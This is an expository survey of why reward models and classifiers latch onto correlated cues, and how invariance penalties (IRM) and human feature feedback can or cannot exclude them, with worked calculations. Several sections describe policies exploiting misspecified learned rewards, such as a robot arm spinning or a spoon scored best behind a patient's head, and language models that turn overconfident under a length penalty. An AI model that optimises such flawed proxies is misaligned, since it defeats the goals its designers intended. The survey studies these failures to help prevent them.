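# Human feature feedback and automatic invariance criteria as ways to rule out correlated cues

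## When training data cannot separate a cue from the real reason

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for obtaining a goal from people when nobody can write that goal down as a formula. A computer fits a function, called the reward model, to human choices or behaviour. The reward model scores any piece of behaviour, and a second stage of training then searches for behaviour that scores highly. A reward model can go wrong by relying on a correlated cue, which is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason it is right. The feature that does make an answer right is called the intended feature. Classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, can go wrong in the same way. If the cue and the intended feature always occur together, the training data may contain nothing that tells them apart, and the information needed to do so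 has to come from another source.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A robot arm has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison in the training data is between a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. A reward model that scores redness fits these answers perfectly, and so does one that scores size. The two models disagree only when a large blue box is compared with a small red one, which never happens in training.

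### Learning from preferences and from demonstrations

Most preference-based reward learning uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let A and B be two trajectories, that is, two recorded stretches of behaviour, and let r(A) and r(B) be their total rewards. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) affects the result.

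In the box example, suppose r = a × size + b × redness, where size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and redness is 1 for a red box and 0 for a blue one. In every training pair, the large red box and the small blue box differ in reward by a + b. Training increases this sum but does not determine how to divide it between a and b, however many pairs of the same kind are added. The model fits the data equally well with a = 5 and b = 0, which rewards only size, or with a = 0 and b = 5, which rewards only redness. For a large blue box and a small red one, the difference is a − b, which the training pairs do not constrain. A routine penalty on large weights would make a and b equal, so the model would give these two boxes the same reward.

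The other common source is demonstrations, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward. In its maximum-entropy form, the probability that a person produces a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward, and training searches for the reward that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. Demonstrations have the same ambiguity. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a robot that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A single demonstrated path may fit a reward for avoiding the laptop, for staying close to the person, for a mixture of the two, or for following a curved path.

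### Why more data of the same kind does not help

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that no amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that would generate exactly the same data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about demonstrations, even in the limit of infinite data.

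The theorems of Skalse and colleagues also show that the problem lies in which pairs of trajectory fragments people compare, rather than in the use of preferences itself. If people compared every possible pair, and made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their answers would determine the reward of everything that can happen. But comparisons that start only from the usual starting points don't constrain the reward of situations that can't be reached from there. A large blue box that never appears in training is, in practice, one of those situations.

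Strong correlation between features does harm even when it isn't perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, built training sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated language-model answers, and varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. Their true reward gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. On test pairs where the correlation was negative, the reward models' accuracy fell from 64.5% after training with no correlation to 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new data like the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so strong correlation also occurs in ordinary data. With infinite data, a model could separate the two features in this experiment, but at realistic dataset sizes the model misjudged how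 much each contributed to the reward.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the effect of more training data in a simulated version of the box problem with cubes. They trained an ordinary reward model on two tasks and raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. With the colours swapped, accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.69 in picking up the larger cube and from 0.67 to 0.77 in placing it, where guessing would give 0.5. At 1,000 comparisons, the same model scored at least 0.95 on data with the original colours. The drop was larger when the reward model worked from camera images. A model trained only on pulling the larger cube fell from 1.00 to 0.05 when the colours were swapped, so it was almost always following colour.

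D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the most accurate model on the training data has to use the cue. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the photograph lacks. A method that excludes cues would therefore lower the lesion classifier's training accuracy, while the box model can ignore redness and still fit its training data equally well.

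### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic study of this failure in preference learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, generated trajectories by adding random actions to a skilled policy (a rule for choosing actions), and used the true reward to decide each comparison. They fitted a reward model to as many as 52,326 comparisons, trained a new policy on it, and compared that policy with a reference policy trained on the true reward. The table lists the new policy's figure first and the reference policy's second.

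| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.10 / 0.83 |
| Feeding a patient | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.60 / 0.99 |
| Scratching an itch | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.01 / 0.97 |

In all three tasks the learned reward ranked the worse policy above the better one. The second stage of training had found behaviour that the reward model scored very highly, in situations unlike those in the comparisons, so a failure to find good behaviour at that stage can't explain the result. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, the reward model had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most training trajectories,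 but with the signed distance a spoon behind the patient's head scores better than one in the mouth.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Distractor features, inputs that play no part in the true reward, did great damage in the reaching task, where performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Angular velocity was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and optimisation amplified this correlation until the arm spun. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the main fault was that the model used a relevant input in the wrong form, which a correct list of relevant inputs would not have fixed.

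Noise in the labels made the problem worse, and test accuracy did little to reveal it. The simulated annotators included one who flipped a tenth of the answers at random and one who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than others with 0.985. Success on the feeding task also dropped from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food, as the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time.

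More data helped some tasks more than others. Feeding success rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.60 with the full set, but reaching success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and scratching success barely changed. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from the new policy's behaviour over 50 rounds, but the problem appeared to persist.

Choosing the comparisons more carefully may do better. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, made six small grid-world tasks with planted cues. In one, the keys that the agent must fetch are mostly yellow during training. Their method asks people to rank the recorded behaviour that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a task with a lava barrier, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, though with five runs per method the statistical evidence is modest.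 In a task about walking to a door, no method did well. The method can also only choose from existing recordings, so if none shows a large blue box, it cannot offer the informative comparison.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models for language models still often overfit to response length and an overly agreeable tone. Removing one such cue can shift the reliance to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small language model against a reward model. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

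### Three sources of extra information

Feature feedback is information people give about which features matter, in addition to their labels, preferences or demonstrations. In the box example, the person adds "because it is larger", or marks size as relevant and colour as irrelevant on a list of inputs (a relevance mask). The reward model must then predict the choice from size.

The second source is a division of the data into environments, which are parts collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals, from different demonstrators or on different tasks. An invariance penalty is a training term that penalizes a predictor whose best fit differs between environments. The best-known method that uses one is invariant risk minimization (IRM). If the large boxes in a second warehouse were blue, the penalty would discourage reliance on redness, because redness would go with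 the preferred box in one warehouse and the rejected box in the other.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and keeps the original labels. A targeted augmentation randomises a correlated cue and leaves the intended features unchanged. For example, repainting the recorded boxes in random colours would make size the only feature that still predicts the preference.

All three methods rely on an assumption that we can't check using the original comparisons. Feature feedback assumes that people are right about what matters. The penalty works only if the warehouses differ in colour and people in both still want the larger box. Augmentation is only partly automatic, because whoever writes the repainting program supplies human feature information by deciding that colour is irrelevant.

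### Four kinds of cue

Which method can work depends a good deal on the cue. Four kinds matter here.

- A *varying cue* has a different relation to the right answer in different available environments. Colour was one in the simulation with cubes, since the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task.
- A *constant cue* has the same relation to the answer in every available environment. If every warehouse stocks large boxes only in red, adding warehouses leaves size and colour as entangled as before.
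- An *unnameable cue* is one that people cannot perceive or cannot put into words. The faint link between arm speed and reward in the reaching task comes close: Tien and colleagues traced it by measuring how the learned reward responded to each input, and a person watching the clips would hardly have mentioned it.
- A *context-dependent cue* matters in some contexts and not in others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the height at which a robot carries an object makes little difference when the gripper is empty and more as the load gets heavier.

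These kinds of cue overlap. A cue can be both constant and unnameable, which is presumably the worst case. Context-dependent cues cause a different problem, because an unqualified statement that the feature is irrelevant will sometimes be wrong.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theorems can establish that a method must exclude a cue, or that it cannot, under stated assumptions and often with unlimited data. They do not show whether a real dataset meets those assumptions. In experiments with planted cues, the researchers know the cue and can reverse it to see whether a model has stopped using it. They also know what help to offer. In the cube simulation, for instance, a program always gave the correct reason. Comparisons of several methods on the same data are better for judging drawbacks and relative merit. Studies of human annotators test whether people can supply the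 information, and experiments on tasks that people cannot judge test whether that information is still useful when people know less than the system does.

The measurements also differ. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data where the training correlation is broken or reversed. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, often the one where the cue misleads. A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and it can expose a particular cue directly.

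Even these tests leave a gap for reward models, since the behaviour that the reward produces is what finally counts. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that a reward model for the video game Seaquest responded mostly to the on-screen score display. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier, yet a policy trained on that noisy reward did somewhat comparably well at the game. A reward model can therefore rely on the wrong cue without much harm to the resulting behaviour, at least until the environment changes in a way that matters.

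## What theory says invariance penalties can exclude

Invariance penalties rest on an idea from causal inference. If a feature is the reason an answer is right, its relation to the answer should stay the same in every environment, while a correlated cue's relation to the answer usually depends on local circumstances. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this idea to build a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It tests every subset of the input variables, keeps those that predict the answer in the same way in every environment, and reports the variables that all the kept subsets share. The procedure needs a list of meaningful variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, so it doesn't suit images or text.

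*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks. Its motivating example is a classifier that distinguishes cows, mostly photographed on grass, from camels, mostly photographed on sand. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the relation between background and label varies, while the animal's shape identifies it equally well in both countries. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together destroys this information.

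### The IRM objective and its practical form

IRM treats a predictor as two parts: a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. The risk R_e is the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

on the condition that in every environment no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower risk than w. Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the same sum without the condition. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the condition has a simple meaning. Among inputs to which Φ gives the same value, the average label must be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

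A small regression example shows how this separates a cause from an effect. Let X₁ be a random number, let Y be X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ be Y plus a little more noise. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting it from X₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and predicting it from both puts more than nine tenths of the weight on X₂. Of these three regressions, only the one on X₁ alone has the same coefficients in both environments. X₂ predicts Y well because it is an effect of Y, so it would be useless in an environment where something else set its value.

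The full objective is hard to optimise, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at the number 1, so that Φ produces the whole prediction, and measures whether multiplying that prediction by some other number w would reduce the risk. If 1 is already the best multiplier in an environment, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero there. IRMv1 minimises

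Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ERM. Fixing w also closes a loophole: with w free, training could shrink the penalty towards zero just by scaling Φ down and w up. The objective is still non-convex even for linear predictors, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### Shape and colour: a worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits tinted red or green. The label depended on the digit's shape, but the tint predicted it better in training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem to two features that take only the values +1 and −1, so one can do the whole calculation by hand.

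Let the label y also be +1 or −1. Shape equals the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour equals it 90% of the time in environment 1 and 80% of the time in environment 2. Take a predictor a·x, which uses a single feature x with weight a. Since x² and y² are always 1, its risk under squared loss is

R_e(a) = mean of (a·x − y)² = a² − 2a·m_e + 1

where m_e is the mean of label times feature in environment e. A feature that agrees with the label in a share p of cases has m = 2p − 1. So m is 0.5 for shape in both environments, and for colour it is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.6 in environment 2. Multiplying the prediction by w, differentiating and setting w = 1 gives

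gradient in environment e = 2a(a − m_e)

The penalty is zero only if this gradient is zero in both environments. For colour, any nonzero a would have to equal both 0.8 and 0.6, so the only solution is a = 0, which ignores colour. For shape, a = 0.5 makes the gradient zero in both.

If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in environment 2 as well, its m is 0.8 in both environments, and a = 0.8 passes.

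| Colour agrees with label (environments 1 and 2) | Predictor | Gradients | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 0.5 × shape | 0 and 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.7 × colour | −0.14 and 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.5 × shape | 0 and 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.8 × colour | 0 and 0 | 0.36 |

When colour's agreement with the label varies between the two environments, a predictor that uses only colour has lower risk than one that uses only shape, but it incurs a small penalty. The shape predictor therefore scores better under the IRM objective only once λ exceeds about 12.5. When colour's agreement with the label is constant, the colour predictor incurs no penalty and scores better at any λ. The two environments are then identical, so the invariance condition has no effect and IRM returns the ERM solution, 0.21 × shape + 0.71 × colour, which follows colour whenever the two disagree.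 On new data where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this solution is right 10% of the time, while the shape predictor is still right 75% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to preferences, so constant cues are again not penalised. Here the label is +1 if the person prefers the first of two behaviours, and the feature value is +1 if the first behaviour has more of that feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, also says that IRM's success depends on the assumption that the training environments vary.

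Excluding a cue also lowers accuracy if the cue would have kept working. In the example with varying colour, following colour gives 85% accuracy on average in training and following shape gives 75%. Shape is the better choice only if colour's agreement with the label later falls below 75%. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cows and camels. It proposes a softer penalty, under which the solution moves gradually from the most predictive one to the invariant one as the penalty's weight increases. Choosing the weight requires some idea of how much future environments will differ from the training ones.

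### Which features pass with unlimited data

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows exactly which sets of variables are invariant when a causal graph generates the variables. A set is invariant if the distribution of the answer, given the variables in the set, is the same in every environment. The main assumption is that no environment changes how the answer depends on its direct causes. Under two further conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the answer and none of its direct or indirect effects. They may also contain bystanders, which are neither causes nor effects. With unlimited data, bystanders are harmless because they add no information once the direct causes are in the set.

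One condition is that, for every set that includes an effect of the answer, some pair of environments must differ in how the set predicts the answer. The other requires the same for every set that leaves out a direct cause. Either condition can fail without the other. Constant colour in the digit problem violates the condition on effects, so a set containing colour passes. If the environments never shift some direct cause, a set without that cause may also pass.

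IRM compares only the average answer across environments, while this theorem requires comparing the whole distribution. Environments can be compared only where they overlap. If one warehouse stocked only boxes under a metre wide and another only larger ones, there would be no size at which to compare them.

In reward learning, an invariance penalty can remove cues that accompany human judgements without influencing them, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. The "answer" in preference data is a person's choice, so the direct causes in the theorem are whatever influences that choice. If people in every environment favour confident-sounding text, confidence is a direct cause of their choices, and the penalty will keep it however many environments there are.

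*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that cues cannot compensate exactly for an intended feature that the model leaves out. With too few environments, more than one set of features can be invariant. In simulations with two features and 200 samples per environment, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives cases where two environments allow two different invariant sets and adding a third environment identifies the correct one.

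With finite data, even testing whether a given set is invariant is difficult. Patel tried two natural test designs that should have wrongly rejected an invariant set 5% of the time. One did so 49% of the time and the other always did. A better design reduced the excess false rejections but did not eliminate them.

### How many environments it takes

Two environments are enough in the digit problem because there is only one cue. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear predictors, but it requires at least d − r + d/r suitably different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that the representation keeps. With 1,000 input dimensions and a representation of 10, that is 1,090 environments. They called the theorem pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

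*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper threshold for classification. In its model, the label is +1 or −1, and both the intended features and the cues are Gaussian. The mean of the intended features depends on the label in the same way in every environment, while the relationship between the cues' mean and the label varies across environments. The learner receives a scrambled mixture of all these features, unlimited data, and the correct environment for each example.

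If the scrambling is linear, whether the IRM condition excludes cues depends on whether there are more environments than cue dimensions. If there are, every non-trivial linear solution that meets the condition uses only the intended features, except in degenerate cases. If there aren't, and the cues' means are linearly independent across environments, a solution that uses cues can meet the condition with a lower risk than the best predictor based on the intended features alone, so the optimum of the IRM objective relies on cues.

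A case with two cues and two environments shows why. Suppose the cues' mean values for a positive label are 0.8 and 0.2 in environment 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in environment 2, with equal noise throughout. Neither cue would pass alone, because its mean changes between environments. But their sum has a mean of 1 in both, so it behaves like a constant cue. In a third environment with means of 0.5 and 0.1, the sum's mean would fall to 0.6, and no other weighting of the two cues gives the same mean in all three environments. In general, each environment adds one equation, and each cue adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy the equations.

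Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, below the threshold, a predictor that uses no intended features can also meet the IRM condition. This predictor makes fewer errors than the intended one in every environment where the combined cue separates the two labels more strongly than the intended features do. They expect image-like data to have far more cue dimensions than environments. If so, two or three demonstrators or tasks would be far too few in reward learning, unless only a few cues matter.

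For non-linear predictors, they prove a different kind of failure by constructing a predictor that uses the intended features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. The share of training data on which it departs from the intended predictor shrinks exponentially as the number of cue dimensions grows. With 1,000 dimensions and a moderate setting of the theorem's margin (ε = 1.5), the bound on that share is about 3 in 100 trillion, so neither the penalty nor any realistic sample would reveal the difference. In a new environment whose cue means are far enough from the training ones, the predictor matches ERM on almost every input. If the cues' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, and ERM's weights were reasonably predictive in all the training environments, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

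The result proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. It still rules out a general guarantee based on a small penalty and low risk. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

Kamath and colleagues have a more favourable result for the full IRM principle. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and the environments belong to a family whose probabilities vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with underlying parameters. Then almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a coincidence like the one between the two cues would be rare. In the Gaussian model the weights can take any value, so they can be chosen to produce one.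 If the probabilities vary only continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation that held in all of them can change outside their range.

### The gap between IRMv1 and the full principle

IRMv1 checks whether rescaling the whole prediction would help. That is a weaker test than the full principle, and Kamath and colleagues worked out what else it lets through in the shape-and-colour problem. Take a predictor u·shape + v·colour. Let s be the mean of label times shape, and c_e the mean of label times colour in environment e. Under squared loss the gradient is zero when

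u² + v² + 2uv·s·c_e = u·s + v·c_e

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another, where colour is different, leaves 2uv·s = v. One way to satisfy it is v = 0, which ignores colour and leads to u = s, the intended predictor. If v is not zero, then u must be 1/(2s), and substituting this back gives

v = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4s²))

These extra solutions exist only if s² is greater than 1/2. For an intended feature that is right more often than not, this means an error rate below 14.64%. In the worked example, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so s² is 0.25, and IRMv1 with a very large λ finds the intended predictor.

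Suppose shape is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. The full principle gives 0.8 × shape. IRMv1 in the limit of large λ gives 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour, which has a lower training risk. When colour's error rate rises to 90%, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for the full principle, 0.28 for ordinary training (ERM) and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution. Here the penalty gives a worse result than ordinary training, and raising λ increases the reliance on colour. More environments don't help as long as colour's error rate stays below 28% in all of them, because the same solution has zero penalty in every one.

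All three predictors still follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so their classification accuracy is the same. The harm is in the size of the predictions, which may matter more for a reward model than for a classifier, because a policy trained on the reward model can gain reward by changing colour.

Sampling noise causes another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape was wrong exactly 25% of the time and shifted the error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour. Such deviations are normal in a finite sample. The strict form of the gradient condition gives the shape predictor at the exact rates, but at the shifted rates its solution is to predict zero for every input. IRMv1 tolerates such noise at moderate λ but collapses to zero as λ grows. So λ has to be large enough to exclude the cue and small enough to avoid this collapse,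 and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

Even the full principle can lead to a poor choice when several features are invariant. In another of their examples, two features predict the label equally well when they are non-zero, but the second is zero more often in some environments than in others. If the second is zero unusually rarely in training, IRM selects it. In the most extreme environments it is almost always zero, and the predictor does no better than always predicting zero. The first feature would have worked equally well in every environment.

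### Why pooled data cannot supply the environments

Many datasets are not divided into environments, and several methods try to infer a division from the inputs and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible in general, with a counterexample that uses the same numbers as the worked example. When the two environments are pooled in equal parts, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different accounts of the data fit these figures.

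- Shape is the intended feature. The label matches it 75% of the time everywhere, and colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the intended feature. The label matches it 85% of the time everywhere, and shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Under either account, both features match the label in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore return the same predictor under both accounts, and under at least one of them that predictor relies on the cue. More generally, the theorem shows that for any such pooled distribution there is another account of the data with different invariant features.

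Lin and colleagues built two versions of a coloured-digit dataset, one with shape as the intended feature and one with colour. A method that infers environments using an ordinarily trained classifier reached 67.2% accuracy on shifted data in the shape version, but only 17.8% in the colour version. The method was biased towards shape, which happens to be the intended feature in the usual benchmark. IRM with the true environments handled both versions.

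Extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, can fill the gap if it meets two requirements. Once the intended features are known, it must not help predict the label any further. And for every cue, there must be a way to use this information to split the data into groups where the cue relates to the label differently. Lin and colleagues show that their method selects the intended features if both requirements are met and fails if either is not. The proofs also assume, among other things, that every feature carries some information of its own and that adding another feature to a cue does not cancel the cue's penalty.

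Dividing the data by the label violates the first requirement, and so does letting an algorithm freely assign examples to environments. In a test on classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate measurements (66.1% against 62.5% accuracy on a new continent). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover. For preference data, the annotator's identity or the time of the comparison might meet the requirements. The comparison's difficulty for the current reward model probably would not, because it depends on the label.

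Someone has to choose which information may define the environments, and that choice depends on beliefs about what causes the label. An invariance penalty is automatic only after this choice. But it still requires less of people than feature feedback does, because a person can record where each example came from without knowing which cues it contains.

### Diversity, sample size and computation

The number of environments is a poor guide to how different they are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures environment diversity with a parameter γ. For given values of the intended features, a cue's average value can differ between environments. γ is the root mean square, over the data, of the largest such difference for any one cue. In the worked example γ is 0.1. If colour's agreement in environment 2 fell from 80% to 70%, γ would be 0.2.

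Their main results are for a linear model with Gaussian noise, where the label depends on the intended features and each cue is a multiple of the label plus noise. If the multiples are the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the intended features. This is the constant cue again, now as a theorem about every possible method that uses only such data. If they differ, the critical number of samples per environment is proportional to

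k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

where d is the total number of dimensions, k the number of intended ones and E the number of environments. With more than twice the critical number, some estimator recovers the intended features with an error that shrinks as data accumulate. With less than half of it, every estimator has a substantial error in the worst case. Doubling γ cuts the required data to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments at the same γ only halves the requirement per environment and leaves the total unchanged.

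The 1/γ² rule assumes that the environments vary the cues in every direction, including weighted combinations such as the sum of two cues. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of cue dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold. With fewer environments, recovery may still be possible if the cues vary in a more limited way. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of them intended. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of intended features among those selected rose from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many samples raised that share from 70% to 100%.

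Even when the data contain enough information to find the intended direction, a practical algorithm may be unable to find it. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments and a single intended direction, in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but takes exponential time. A fast algorithm that came close to the intended direction from the same data would also be able to find a hidden combination of a few variables that predicts the label, which they assume is hard. Well-known conjectures about finding hidden structure in random graphs motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the conjectures imply it.

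The barrier is therefore a conditional, worst-case result. It shows that some problems are hard if the assumption holds, but not how often practical datasets resemble them. The construction also limits what the result implies about cues, because its cue is a single separate input that is easy to detect by comparing environments. All the difficulty lies in finding the intended direction among the remaining inputs, so deleting the cue by hand would leave the problem just as hard. Under the same assumption, the result rules out a fast method that finds the intended features whenever the data identify them.

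Gu and colleagues have a companion result that rests on a more standard assumption. The problem is to decide, from the exact correlations between all variables in two environments, whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero best linear predictor in both. This is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It remains NP-hard when the data identify the intended variables. This is also a worst-case result, but here the difficulty comes from telling stable relations from unstable ones, since the best ordinary linear predictor is easy to find from the same correlations.

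Both groups describe easier cases. The method of Gu and colleagues is fast when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Zhou and colleagues list four helpful conditions, including that few inputs matter and that each cue's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. They suggest that anyone planning to use an invariance method first check each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and look at the range. In the worked example, the range is 0.2 for colour and 0 for shape, so the check separates them. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments, both ranges are 0, and the check cannot distinguish the cue from the intended feature.

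## What theory says named features and chosen transformations can exclude

A constant cue passes every invariance penalty, but people who know that it doesn't matter can still rule it out by saying so. A short calculation shows that one such statement is enough for a linear reward model. It also shows that a wrong statement has as strong an effect as a right one, and that the error may not show up in the training data.

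### Naming a feature in the box example

Let size be +1 for a large box and −1 for a small one, and let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The reward model is

r = w_s × size + w_c × colour

As before, comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones determine only the sum of the two weights. If the person picks the large red box 90% of the time, the best fit sets the difference in reward, 2(w_s + w_c), to ln 9, so w_s + w_c ≈ 1.10.

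Now the person adds that colour is irrelevant. One way to use this is to add random noise to the colour input and penalise the change in reward, as Hwang and colleagues do in *Masked IRL* with noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Noise of size ε changes a linear reward by w_c × ε, and the average of ε is one half, so the average absolute change is |w_c|/2. Training then minimises

loss(w_s + w_c) + λ × |w_c|/2

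The loss depends only on the sum, so training can move all the weight from colour to size without fitting the choices any worse. It will do so for any λ above zero. In the digit example, by contrast, IRM needed a λ above about 12.5 because the invariant predictor fitted the training data less well than the cue did.

| Named as irrelevant | w_s | w_c | Training loss | Predicted chance of choosing a large blue box over a small red one |
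|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | undetermined | undetermined | 0.325 | undetermined |
| Colour | 1.10 | 0 | 0.325 | 90% |
| Size, by mistake | 0 | 1.10 | 0.325 | 10% |
| Both, with λ of 1.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

If the person names size by mistake, the model ends up relying on colour alone, with exactly the same loss on both the training data and new comparisons of the same kind, so neither a held-out test set nor more data would expose the mistake. Naming neither feature leaves the tie as it was. Only naming both visibly worsens the model's predictions, because the penalty then falls on the sum and pushes the model towards guessing.

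Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, showed the same pattern in a neural network. They made images of 5 × 5 pixels in which two rules each separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant and penalised the slope of the network's output with respect to them, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included annotated ones. A network that could use neither rule did no better than guessing.

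Both rules in that dataset are equally correct, so the mask alone determined which one the network learned. Ross and colleagues also suggest a procedure for when nobody can write a mask in advance. They train a model, mark the inputs it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another. An expert then chooses between the resulting models, which may be easier than listing the irrelevant inputs.

### What a statement covers

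Saying that colour is irrelevant rules out less than saying that only size matters. Suppose the large red boxes are also glossy and the small blue ones are matt. The fit then depends on the sum of the weights on size, colour and gloss. If a person marks only colour as irrelevant, size and gloss still fit the data equally well. A complete relevance mask, which marks every input except size as irrelevant, removes both colour and gloss, but it also removes any relevant feature that the person forgot.

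A mask works within a single environment but needs an entry for each cue, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues needed more environments than cue dimensions. Somebody must know the cue, and the model must have an input that corresponds to it. The mask will miss a cue that nobody can name, unless it happens to exclude that cue along with everything else.

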